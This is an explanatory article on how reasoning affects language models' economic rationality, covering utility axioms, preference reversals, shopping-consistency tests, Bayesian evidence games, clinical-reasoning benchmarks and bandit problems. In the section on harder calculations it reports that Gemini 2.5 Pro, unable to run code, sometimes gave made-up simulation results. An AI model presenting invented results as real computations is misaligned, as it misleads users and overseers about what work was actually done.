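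The usual argument for transitivity is that violating it can cost money. Suppose a chooser prefers a ticket to Rome over one to Paris, Paris over Oslo, and Oslo over Rome, each strongly enough to pay $1 for the swap. It starts with the Rome ticket and pays a trader $1 to swap it for Oslo, then $1 to swap Oslo for Paris, then $1 to swap Paris for Rome. The chooser now has its original ticket and $3 less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

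In 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson extended arguments of this kind to all four axioms, arguing first for completeness and then using it to support the other three. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that these arguments are weaker than AI researchers often assume, and that the drawbacks of maximising expected utility can outweigh its benefits for the chooser. A chooser that foresees the whole series of trades can also refuse the first one, but a model that considers each offer in a new conversation can't do this.

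Even if the argument works, it rules out very little. An agent that always prefers the worse payoff satisfies all four axioms. It takes $10 over $20 and a 20% chance of a prize over an 80% chance, and its utility is minus the amount of money. It can compare any two payoffs, and its ranking contains no cycles because it reverses the ordinary ranking. It is indifferent between a sure $20 and an even chance of $30 or $10, as continuity requires. Adding a 33% chance of $10 to both sides of a choice doesn't change which side it prefers. This agent would give its money to anyone who asked, even though no trader could exploit it through a cycle of trades.

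### What reasoning changed in small models

Tak and colleagues tested small open models, including the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3, which can run with reasoning on or off, and the reasoning and conversational versions of Olmo 3 7B. The models that reasoned broke the axioms less often, but a model could satisfy an axiom and still choose badly. In one example, Qwen3-8B answered "Indifferent" when given a choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, even though its reasoning included the fact that real daily interest is far below 5%. That answer would satisfy completeness if the model repeated it with the options in the opposite order.

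Better evidence for reasoning comes from a separate set of questions with no instruction to maximise money. Each offered a choice between a sure amount of $10 to $100 and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of winning. The gamble's expected value was 5% to 15% above or below the sure amount. For example, a 40% chance of $55 is worth $22 on average, 10% more than a sure $20. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at the point where the two had equal expected value. Models without reasoning often gambled at nearly the same rate however good the gamble was. Qwen3 uses the same weights with reasoning on or off, so training can't explain the difference between its two modes.

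The reasoning models still strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, a pattern economists call ambiguity aversion. In one question, a model would win $30 by drawing a red ball from one of two urns. The first held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the second held 50 balls in an unknown mix. Since there was no reason to expect one colour over the other in the second urn, the chance of red was 50% in both. Most models chose the first urn almost every time, far more often than people typically do. The conversational version of Olmo 3 mostly chose based on the order of the options, which made it seem neutral.

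Choosing the known urn once costs nothing on average, and a chooser might reasonably suspect that somebody had stacked the other one. The preference becomes inconsistent if the chooser also picks the known urn when black wins, because red and black can't both be less than 50% likely in the unknown urn. Only red wins in the published question, so the results don't show whether the models were inconsistent in this way. The known urn always had even odds, so the results also don't show how much money the models would give up to avoid unknown odds. The axiom tests used stated odds, so they could not detect ambiguity aversion. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that some people might want this caution in a system that faces real uncertainty.

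Reasoning also left Qwen3-4B with prices that a trader could exploit. The researchers asked the model for the most it would pay for everyday objects, such as a mug or a notebook, and the least it would accept for one it owned. On average it would pay $7.89 and accept $5.17. At those prices, a trader could repeatedly sell the model an object and buy it back for $2.72 less. People usually ask for more than they would pay, which can make them miss a worthwhile sale but doesn't let anyone take their money through repeated trades. All the models in this test had selling prices below their buying prices. Tak and colleagues suspected that the word "sell" suggested wanting to get rid of something, but Qwen3-4B's selling price stayed low even when a buyer approached it about an unexpected gift.

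### A frightened model can stay consistent

Tak and colleagues then tried to shift the models' choices with emotions. In one method, they prompted the model to pretend to feel an emotion such as fear. In the other, they added a pattern derived from emotional text to the numbers inside the network.

Under the fear prompt, Qwen3-4B almost stopped gambling. It took the sure amount whether the gamble was worth 15% less or 15% more. It also rejected every coin flip in a set, including one with a $14 win or a $5 loss, which gains $4.50 on average. Its axiom score fell only modestly, so that score alone is not enough to show that the model's choices had stopped following the payoffs across the range tested.

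The contrast may partly reflect how the questions were worded. The continuity and independence questions included an instruction to maximise money, which may have counteracted the fear prompt, and the gambles did not. The gambles' 15% advantage is also small enough that the square-root chooser without savings, from the first section, would refuse all of them too. Even with a 70% chance of winning, that chooser needs the gamble's expected value to be about 43% higher than the sure amount. Refusing the coin flips is harder to justify, because turning down an equal chance of losing $5 or winning $14 means weighing losses at least 2.8 times as heavily as gains.

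An agent that refused every gamble would violate continuity, since it would choose a sure $20 over even a 99.9% chance of $30. But researchers would need to ask about gambles with very favourable odds to detect the violation.

The model's refusals were not necessarily mistakes in reasoning. In the researchers' illustration, the model calculates that the gamble has the higher expected value, then declines it because the user wants it to show fear. An anger prompt instead led Qwen3-4B to take gambles worth less than the sure amount. Reasoning models followed the emotional prompts more closely than conversational models did. Reasoning therefore seems to help a model pursue whatever aim the prompt suggests, even if it loses money. Changing the network's internal numbers had smaller effects than prompting and mostly left the models responsive to payoffs.

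### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

People often choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one, which has the larger prize. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported these preference reversals in 1971. In 2026 a researcher ran a preregistered test for them in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5.

The experiment used 28 pairs of this kind and eight in which one gamble was clearly better. For each pair, the researcher asked the model which gamble it preferred and, in separate conversations, what price it would sell each one for. Each model answered every question ten times in each of three wordings, at both its lowest and highest reasoning effort, for a total of 25,920 calls.

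Because each answer came from a new conversation, the researcher compared rates rather than individual answers. The inconsistency rate is c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v, where c is the share of choices that go to the safer bet and v is the probability that the safer bet gets the higher price, with a tie counting as half. If a model chooses the safer bet 80% of the time, prices it higher 30% of the time and prices both bets equally 10% of the time, then v is 0.35 and the rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 59%.

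Two sets of random answers will disagree fairly often by chance, so the researcher also calculated a lower bound, the least disagreement possible for any pairing of choices with prices. It equals the difference between c and v, which is 45% in the example. A model that answered every question by coin flip would have a disagreement rate of 50% and a lower bound of zero.

| Main wording, average of four models | Lowest effort | Highest effort |
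|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

At the lowest effort, the rate of disagreement was close to what coin flips would produce, but the lower bound rules out that explanation. Most of the disagreement was also in the direction Lichtenstein and Slovic found in people. All four models became more consistent at the highest effort; Claude improved the most and GPT-5.5 the least. When one gamble was clearly better, choices and prices rarely disagreed, so the models could compare gambles.

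The total rate fell by 17.7 points, but the lower bound fell by only 7.1. The other 10.6 points came from the part of the rate above the bound, which depends on how much a model's answers vary between attempts. More than half of the improvement therefore seems to have come from steadier answers, and the rest from choices and prices moving closer together. A model's answers can become steadier even if its choices still contradict its prices.

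The measure penalizes a model that sensibly prices two bets with the same expected value at exactly that value, because the tie makes the rate 50% whichever bet the model chooses. Some pairs had nearly equal expected values, so ties may account for part of the remaining 30.7%. Longer visible answers, rather than the reasoning before them, may also explain part of the improvement. These answers were about ten times longer on average at the highest effort, although Gemini's did not get longer and its consistency still improved.

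### Preferences that should strengthen as an option improves

Language models might have preferences about much more than gambles. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used forced choices between pairs of outcomes and reported that models have coherent value systems covering a wide range of outcomes, with larger models being more coherent. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test of coherence. If a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

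The researchers took 100 of the original outcomes and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three worse and three better versions of each. People reviewed these versions, and the researchers kept only the sets that another model, GPT-5.5, could rank correctly. They then compared all seven versions, including the original, with 30 other outcomes, asking each question 20 times and balancing the order of the options. A model passed a comparison if its rate of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

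| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The smallest model with reasoning did better than either larger model without it. With reasoning, the models still failed between a quarter and two fifths of the comparisons, and the largest did worse than the middle one.

As with the preference reversals, steadier answers may explain part of the gain, since a single changed answer out of 20 can turn a pass into a failure. A model that always picked the first option would also pass everything, because it would choose each version half the time. To address this, Ajayi and colleagues added measures of whether the rate rises. They also changed the prompt when they turned reasoning on, so reasoning is not the only difference between the two conditions.

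Other evidence on model size and reasoning effort is mixed. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. Circular preferences were rarer in more capable models, but those models differed in size and training as well as reasoning. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) varied the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 5 on questions that required a single-letter answer. Higher effort made the model reason more often but had no detectable effect on its choices.

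### Near-perfect consistency without long reasoning

Economists often test consistency with shopping decisions. Suppose a shopper has 100 points to spend on meat and tomatoes. In the first round, meat costs 1 point a unit and tomatoes cost 2, and the shopper buys 20 units of meat and 40 of tomatoes. In the second round, the prices swap, and the shopper buys 40 units of meat and 20 of tomatoes. In each round, the shopper could have bought the other round's basket for 80 points. The first purchase therefore implies that the shopper prefers the first basket, and the second implies the reverse.

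The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some utility function can explain a set of purchases if and only if the purchases contain no such contradictions, including contradictions that span several rounds. The usual score measures how far the budgets would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear. A perfectly consistent chooser scores 1, and the example scores 0.8.

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave this test to GPT-3.5, a conversational model. The model made 25 decisions in each of four settings: dividing points between two risky assets, between money now and money in a month, between itself and a stranger, and between meat and tomatoes. Over 100 repetitions, its average consistency scores were between 0.997 and 0.999, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for a sample of Americans. The test can detect random choices, since 99.9%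 of simulated subjects who chose at random contradicted themselves.

But the test can't distinguish a considered preference from a fixed rule. A model that always spent 50 points on each good would score exactly 1. It would also seem to respond to prices, because 50 points buy more of whatever is cheaper. Chen and colleagues used this response as an extra check, and GPT-3.5 did very well on it. An even split would have passed both tests, although their estimates suggest that GPT-3.5 did more than that.

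In the setting with two risky assets, only one paid out, and each had a 50% chance of doing so. Suppose each point buys a payout of $2 in one asset and $1 in the other. Putting all 100 points in the better asset earns $100 on average, while splitting them evenly earns $75. A very cautious chooser might split them evenly, but so would a model that ignored the prices, and both would get the same consistency score.

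GPT-3.5's choices became less consistent after a small change of wording. The original questions stated how many units one point would buy. When the researchers instead stated how many points one unit cost, keeping the budgets the same, its average consistency scores fell to between 0.698 and 0.901. In three of the four settings, its purchases no longer responded sensibly to prices. Its scores also fell when it had to choose from 11 fixed options. Both changes lowered people's scores too, but by less.

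Later conversational models also scored well, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaging 0.994 or above in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025). Giving the models personas, such as different occupations, changed their preferences in other economic games but not their consistency on this test. Scores this high leave almost no room for reasoning to improve them.

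In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 conversational models choose between investment portfolios by writing a single token, with no written reasoning. When one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk, every model favoured it. Eleven of the 12 had transitive preferences in at least 95% of the cases that could test this. These results average over both orders of the options, which hides a strong bias. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the models heavily favoured one label. Adding a clearly worse third portfolio, which should have been irrelevant, also changed the odds between the original two.

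All 12 models were averse to risk, to very different degrees. According to the estimates, Qwen3-8B would choose a portfolio with a 12% expected return and a 35% standard deviation over one with an 8% expected return and a 20% standard deviation, while Ministral 3 8B would do the opposite. Both models had highly transitive preferences, so the transitivity test doesn't show which one would invest a particular person's money more suitably.

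### Consistency as a training signal

Developers can train a model to have a particular attitude to risk, but they must specify that attitude first. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two targets, one almost indifferent to risk and the other clearly risk-averse, and its choices closely matched the target in each case.

Andrews proposes a training signal that needs no correct answers or human ratings. A developer would generate many choice problems, such as shopping decisions at random prices, and penalise the model whenever its answers contradicted one another. This makes the method appealing for gambles, where a good choice can still turn out badly. The developer could also describe the same problem in several ways and penalise the model for changing its answer, which would address the weakness that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-3.5.

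The proposal does not include a training experiment, and Andrews warns that a fully consistent model's beliefs and utility function "could be terrible". For example, a model that learned to always spend 50 points on each good would have a shopping penalty of zero. Developers would therefore need to combine the penalty with a measure of whether the choices are good.

Consistency may still be a useful sign of quality in practice. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the chances that a share's next daily return would fall in various ranges, then calculated the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from contradictions in the answers. One model gave two neighbouring ranges chances of 40.00% and 38.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67%. A bettor could buy a bet paying $1 on each of the two ranges for a total of 78.33 cents and sell one on the combined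 range for 81.67 cents, gaining about 3 cents whatever the return.

The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. But their Brier scores, which measure the squared error of probability forecasts, differed by only about a tenth, while the guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold. The models ran at their default reasoning settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Following an explicit procedure did not guarantee consistency. GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent of the 15 models, became much less so when prompted to count how many past returns fell in each range and adjust those frequencies using its judgement.

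## Gathering evidence and drawing conclusions from it

The gambles and shopping questions so far came with odds, prices or a list of past results, but in many decisions the chooser has to collect the evidence first. A doctor can reach the wrong diagnosis by ordering a useless test or by misreading a useful one, and scoring only the diagnosis doesn't show which happened. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game that measures the two kinds of error separately. More reasoning made models much better at interpreting evidence, but only a little better at choosing what to look at.

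### Bayes' rule with four buttons

The player sees four buttons, A to D. One of them shows red 90% of the time and green 10% of the time. The other three show each colour half the time. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds. In each round the game hides some of the buttons at random, so the player can't always press the one it wants. After the last round, the player names the button it thinks favours red. Only this final answer counts, unlike in the next section's games, where each choice also earns a reward.

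Bayes' rule gives the correct belief after each press. The player multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the result if that hypothesis were true, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence, P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the biased one. Suppose the player presses A and sees red. If A is the biased button, red had a 90% chance, which gives 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. If one of the other three is biased, red had a 50% chance, which gives 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. These add up to 0.6, so the probability that A is biased rises to 0.225 / 0.6, or 37.5%. After a second red on A, the two products are 0.375 × 0.9 = 0.3375 and 0.625 × 0.5 = 0.3125, and the probability rises to about 52%.

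A green is stronger evidence than a red. If the first press had shown green, the probability that A is biased would have dropped from 25% to 6.25%. The biased button is 1.8 times as likely as the others to show red but only 0.2 times as likely to show green, so it takes almost three reds to offset one green.

The same arithmetic shows which button to press. Suppose the player has seen one red on A and has one press left. Pressing B would leave the player's overall chance of being right at 37.5%, because A is still the best answer if B shows green and ties with B if B shows red. Pressing A again would raise that chance to 44.2%, because a green would make the player switch to another button.

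Guiomar and colleagues extended this calculation to full games by working backwards from the last round through 490,314 possible combinations of reds and greens. With these odds, the best policy is to press whichever visible button is most likely to be the biased one. A player who does that, and names the most likely button at the end, wins 41.7% of two-round games and 83.4% of 15-round games. The average over all lengths is 67.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

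### What people and models lost

Forty-six people completed 100 games each. Guiomar and colleagues also tested 28 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on at least 1,400 games per condition. Eight were reasoning models that ran at both low and high reasoning effort. Most of the others had to answer with a single token.

The researchers split each player's shortfall into two parts. They kept the player's presses and calculated how often someone who applied Bayes' rule to the results would have won. Sampling loss is the gap between the ideal 67.8% and that win rate, and it comes from pressing the wrong buttons. Inference loss is the gap between that win rate and the player's actual win rate. People lost 1.5 percentage points through sampling and 5.8 through inference, and won about 61% of their games.

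| Player | Sampling loss, low effort | Sampling loss, high effort | Inference loss, low effort | Inference loss, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.9 | 4.1 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | 7.3 | 6.4 | 15.6 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.4 | 4.6 | 22.8 | 2.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 9.1 | 7.8 | 21.5 | 5.8 |
| Grok 3 mini | 6.2 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Across the eight models, high effort cut inference loss by an average of 10.9 points and sampling loss by 3.0. Grok 3 mini was an exception because it already interpreted its evidence almost perfectly at low effort. At high effort, most models interpreted evidence better than people, but every model in the study had a higher sampling loss than people. That difference was small enough to be due to chance only for Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort.

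High effort also helped models use the extra evidence in longer games. Their success rose by 40 points on average between two-round and 15-round games, almost as much as the ideal player's. For models limited to one token, it rose by only about 3 points.

The effort comparison keeps each model's weights fixed, so training can't explain these gains. The study's comparison of 19 open models doesn't separate the effects of training from those of written reasoning. The type of model accounted for 86% of the variation in success and size for only 9%, but the types also differed in how much the researchers let them write. Size can matter more in other tests. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models evidence over many turns of a conversation and found that larger models accumulated it better, occasionally matching Bayes' rule.

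People had one advantage because their screen didn't let them press hidden buttons, while the models typed letters and sometimes chose a hidden button, which wasted the round. Models made fewer of these mistakes at high effort, which could have explained some of the improvement. But when Guiomar and colleagues excluded games with invalid presses, high effort still cut inference loss by 10.4 points and sampling loss by 3.9.

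### Memory and decisiveness

A player can misread evidence by forgetting some of it or by remembering it but not acting on it. To tell these apart, Guiomar and colleagues fitted a formula to each player's choices. Two of its parameters matter most for the final answer.

The memory parameter, β, sets how much the result of each press counts. All results count equally when β is zero, as Bayes' rule requires. A player with a positive β forgets older results. A player with a negative β is stubborn, and each new result counts for less than the one before. If β is −0.1, the last of 15 results counts about a quarter as much as the first.

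Sharpness (κ) controls how strongly the player's beliefs affect its choice. Ignoring any preference for particular letters, the chance of naming a button is proportional to the probability the player assigns to it, raised to the power κ. Suppose a player has seen only two reds, both on A, and so assigns 52% to A and 16% to each other button. It names A 25% of the time with a κ of 0, 52% with a κ of 1, and 78% with a κ of 2. Since A is the best answer here, a higher κ is always better.

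GPT-5's κ rose from 0.67 at low effort to 2.06 at high effort, which in this example would raise its rate of naming A from 42% to 79%. People's κ was 1.71. GPT-5's memory was close to perfect at both settings, so most of its improvement came from acting on evidence it already had. Similarly, in the fitted results for gambles, reasoning models chose more deterministically (the β in that formula is a different parameter).

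A third parameter describes how strongly the player's presses follow its beliefs as evidence builds up. It was 3.8 for the ideal player, 1.7 for people, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the reasoning models at high effort. GPT-5 improved from 0.15 to 0.63 but remained well below people.

Guiomar and colleagues found the biggest change in memory in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Its β was −2.3 at low effort, which means that the second result counted about a tenth as much as the first and the third hardly counted at all. At high effort, β was −0.05. But the low-effort estimate can't be taken literally. A player with that β and the fitted κ of only 0.25 would do little better than guessing, whereas the model's losses imply that it won about 46% of its games. Guiomar and colleagues warn that β is hard to estimate for players whose final choices look nearly random.

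### One game in gpt-oss-20b

A published example shows the kind of mistake that the memory parameter is meant to capture. After 15 rounds, gpt-oss-20b had these results:

| Button | Reds | Greens | Share of reds | Probability by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 75% | 44% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 50% | 14% |
| C | 5 | 2 | 71% | 29% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 50% | 14% |

C had been the favourite for most of the game. After ten rounds it stood at 62%, but a second green in round 11 cut it to 24% and put A ahead. At low effort the model answered C after writing one line, which said that it had seen C twice and that both results were red. This description was true only of the first two rounds. At high effort it listed all 15 results, counted the colours for each button, recounted them, and correctly answered A.

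The model compared each button's share of reds, which happened to give the same answer as Bayes' rule. Suppose one button had shown a single red, and another had shown eight reds and a green. The first has the higher share, 100% against 89%, but the second is about 12 times as likely to be the biased one. The model's reasoning also included several paragraphs on whether the biased button might favour green, although the instructions ruled that out. Careful counting seems to have been enough to fix the mistake, even with an imperfect rule for using the counts.

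Guiomar and colleagues then recorded gpt-oss-20b's activations, the values its layers compute as it processes text, over 50 games at each effort setting. They averaged the activations over the last five tokens of reasoning in every round. A linear formula could predict the model's choice from these averages at either setting. In one game, the evidence shifted from favoring C to favoring A around round 11. In round 12, the high-effort activations moved away from the pattern typical of choosing C, and from round 14 they stayed near the pattern for A. The low-effort activations stayed near the pattern for C throughout.

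This fits the account that high effort corrects a persistent memory, but it is weak evidence for it. The movement comes from a single game, and the researchers describe the link as a correlation. In the last few tokens of its reasoning, a model also tends to write the letter it is about to choose. The choice was easiest to predict from the early and middle layers, and early layers largely reflect which words are in the text, so the formula may have been detecting a letter the model had just written. As a check, the researchers applied the formula from one effort setting to the other, and it failed. They take this as evidence against this explanation, but the formula could also have failed because the model phrases its conclusions differently at each setting.

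### Why sampling improved less

Reasoning reduced the inference loss more than the sampling loss partly because the models had less to lose by sampling badly. At low effort, GPT-5 pressed buttons with almost no regard for the evidence, yet lost only 7.3 points by doing so. A player who ignores the evidence in the final answer wins 25% of the time and can lose more than 50 points in a long game. The two reductions are closer in proportion. High effort cut the inference loss by about four fifths, from roughly 14 points to 3, and the sampling loss by more than a third, from 8 points to 5. But people lost only 1.5 points through sampling, so the models still had room to improve.

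Reasoning improved sampling less than it improved the final answer, but a shortage of reasoning doesn't explain the difference. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens per sampling round and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer. Guiomar and colleagues conclude that reasoning doesn't help simply by adding computation. However, the token counts come from one model, and a model may also write a lot because it can't decide.

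Choosing a button and giving the final answer require different calculations. For the final answer, the model can count the reds and greens so far. To choose a button properly, it has to consider every possible result of pressing each one, work out what it would answer after each result, and do the same for all the remaining rounds. Pressing the current favourite is a shortcut, but not an obvious one. Many people would think it sensible to try the buttons they know least about, and a model that reaches the same conclusion will press the wrong ones. People followed the shortcut more closely than the models did, especially when the favourite was hidden and they had to press the next most likely button.

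Training may also matter. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in the first section, learned from problems that contained everything needed to solve them. If other developers trained their models similarly, those models had far more practice using information than deciding what to ask for. Nobody has tested this explanation on the button game.

Guiomar and colleagues used only one set of odds, so the size of the gap could change in a different game. Reasoning might help more or less with sampling if the best press were harder to work out or a bad one carried a larger penalty.

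### Harder calculations

Other experiments confirm that reasoning helps models apply Bayes' rule when the prompt includes the strength of each piece of evidence. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The model received the starting probability of each class, formulas for how likely each result was, and the results so far, and had to give the probability of every class. The proteins were fictional, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

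None of the five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-35B, came close to the correct probabilities without reasoning. The newer ones often picked the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning on, the three models that supported it got almost exactly the right probabilities, however many experiments they had seen. Their remaining mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors. They also tended to check correct answers repeatedly, for thousands of tokens.

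Filbry and colleagues also compared each model with an ideal agent that updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule and used them to choose its own experiments. Without reasoning, the models ended up assigning the true class a probability over 30 points lower than the ideal agent did. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent. This looks better than the sampling results in the button game, but the comparison measures choosing and interpreting experiments together. With only six experiments to choose from, a model could do well even if its choices were mediocre.

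Written reasoning alone failed when the formulas had no exact solution and the model needed to run a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported made-up simulation results. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

The researchers also had models play Twenty Questions, guessing an animal from yes-or-no answers. Each model had to estimate the strength of the evidence itself, by estimating how likely each animal was to get a "yes". The researchers then checked whether its final probabilities followed from those estimates. Reasoning made all three models more consistent, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. But the test measures only internal consistency, so a model that wrongly treated penguins as able to fly would pass if it applied the mistake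 uniformly.

### How far a new finding should shift a diagnosis

Doctors rarely know exactly how strong a piece of evidence is. Suppose a patient has a 10% probability of having a disease before the doctor finds a symptom that is three times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. Bayes' rule raises the probability to 25%. A model that estimates the symptom is 20 times as common will get 69%, even if its arithmetic is correct.

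Medical schools test this kind of judgement with script concordance tests. The test-taker reads a short case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then learns something new and rates how much it raises or lowers the chance that the diagnosis or treatment is right. For example, a doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung, then learns that the patient has just come off a long flight. According to *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, the score depends on how closely the answers match those of a panel of experts, who may disagree. Under the usual scoring, if six experts choose "somewhat more likely", three choose "unchanged" and one chooses "much more likely", those answers earn full credit, half credit and one-sixth credit.

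Liam McCoy and colleagues put 750 such questions to ten models and published the results in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. They compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 senior physicians. According to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, the models often matched or beat the students but not the senior residents or physicians. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored highest, with 67.8%. Its conversational model GPT-4o had the next highest published score, 63.9%, ahead of the reasoning models o1-preview (58.2%), DeepSeek-R1 (55.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (52.1%).

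Reasoning models chose the extreme answers too often, and models in general failed to recognise when new information should change nothing. According to the University of Alberta's press release, *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025), some changes meant to improve reasoning made this overconfidence worse. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, reported the surprising result that o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, even though o1-preview usually did better on other medical tests.

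The results don't show that reasoning caused the extreme answers. GPT-4o and o1-preview differ in more than reasoning, and o3, also a reasoning model, beat both.

The scoring also penalizes extreme answers whether or not they are right. The answer counted as correct is the one the panel preferred, and nobody checks it against what happened to patients. If experts tend to avoid the ends of the scale, a model can gain points by avoiding them too, without judging the evidence any better. The scale also has no numbers, so two people who agree that a finding raises the probability of a disease from 2% to 10% could reasonably choose different answers, because the disease is now five times as likely but still improbable. The scores may therefore reflect how a model uses the scale as well as how well it weighs evidence. Still, if an irrelevant detail changes a model's answer, the model has made a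 mistake that scoring habits can't explain.

A larger comparison from 2026 had results more favorable to reasoning models. Rao and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 models on clinical cases. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the models did well at the final diagnosis when they had comprehensive information, but poorly at listing the possible diagnoses when information was missing. *LLMs Fall Short on Clinical Reasoning Tasks* reports that reasoning models did modestly better than the others.

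### Carrying an estimate forward

A patient's condition changes from hour to hour, so a model used in hospital would have to revise its estimate repeatedly. If it starts a new conversation each time, its estimates may contradict one another. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film's rating passing various thresholds. In separate conversations, the answers were inconsistent in more than half of the tests for almost every model and type of contradiction. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

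Showing a model its earlier estimate can make its next one less accurate, though it may also make the model more consistent. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. Eight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters estimated each patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours, either from the current record alone or with their own previous assessment added. Adding the previous assessment raised the average error of all eight models, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points.

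The increase was largest for Qwen3-8B, but that model was barely useful to begin with. Given one record that was followed by ventilation within a day and one that wasn't, it ranked them correctly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its failures may be weak evidence about models that can predict the outcome.

Zeng and Zhang then kept the patient's record the same and replaced the earlier estimate with a number they made up. Raising that number from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 points on average. Some influence would be reasonable if the earlier estimate rested on information missing from the current record, and nothing in the model's input showed that the number was invented. In normal use, though, the model could count the same evidence twice, once from the record and again through an earlier estimate based on much the same signs.

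They also kept the earlier estimate fixed and altered the patient's breathing measurements. The models' estimates moved in the right direction, and further with larger changes. A repeated measurement hardly affected them, which is more sensible than what McCoy and colleagues saw with irrelevant details. But a strong worsening raised the estimated risk by 45 points, while an equally large improvement lowered it by only 26. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how much room the estimate had to rise or fall.

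Equal changes in a measurement needn't be equally strong evidence, so this may not be the flaw they take it for. In the button game, a green counts for almost three reds, and a player who reacted equally to both would be wrong. To show that the models overreact to bad news, we would need to know how much each change alters a patient's risk. The finding about earlier estimates is more troubling because it comes with a measured loss of accuracy. Prompts that told the model to consider the evidence first, or to avoid anchoring on its previous answer, did not make its updates reliable.

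## Repeated choices with rewards

In the button game, a press only provided information. In many decisions, each choice also brings a gain or a loss. A website testing five advertisements loses money whenever it shows a bad one, and a doctor who tries a new drug on a patient gives up the result the usual drug would have given. In 2024, language models handled even simple versions of this problem badly, mostly because they stopped trying options too early. Reasoning has since reduced the losses, but it seems to help models use the results they have more than seek out new ones.

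### Bandits and regret

The standard version of the problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. The chooser faces several options with unknown average rewards and picks one each round. It sees the reward from that option, but not the rewards the others would have given.

Researchers usually measure performance by regret, the payoff lost compared with always taking the best option. Suppose one option pays $1 60% of the time and another pays $1 40% of the time. Choosing the second option adds 20 cents of regret each time, whatever it pays in that round.

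A greedy chooser always takes the option with the best average so far, so it can get stuck on the worse one. If it tries both options once, there is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the better one pays nothing and the worse one pays $1. The greedy chooser then never tries the better option again, because that option's average is zero and the worse option's average always stays above zero. Over 100 rounds, it can expect to earn about $20 less than if it had always chosen the better option. A chooser that tries both options equally often avoids this trap, but its expected shortfall is $10 every time.

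The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, gives each option a bonus that shrinks as the chooser learns about it. The rule adds the bonus to the option's average payoff and takes the option with the highest total. In a simple version, the bonus for an option tried n times is √(1/n):

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Times tried | 16 | 4 |
| Times it paid $1 | 10 | 2 |
| Average payoff | 0.625 | 0.5 |
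| Bonus | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.875 | 1.0 |

A has the higher average, but the rule picks B because B's average is still uncertain after only four tries. If B then gives no reward, its total falls to 0.85 and the rule goes back to A. If B gives a reward, its total rises to 1.05 and the rule picks it again.

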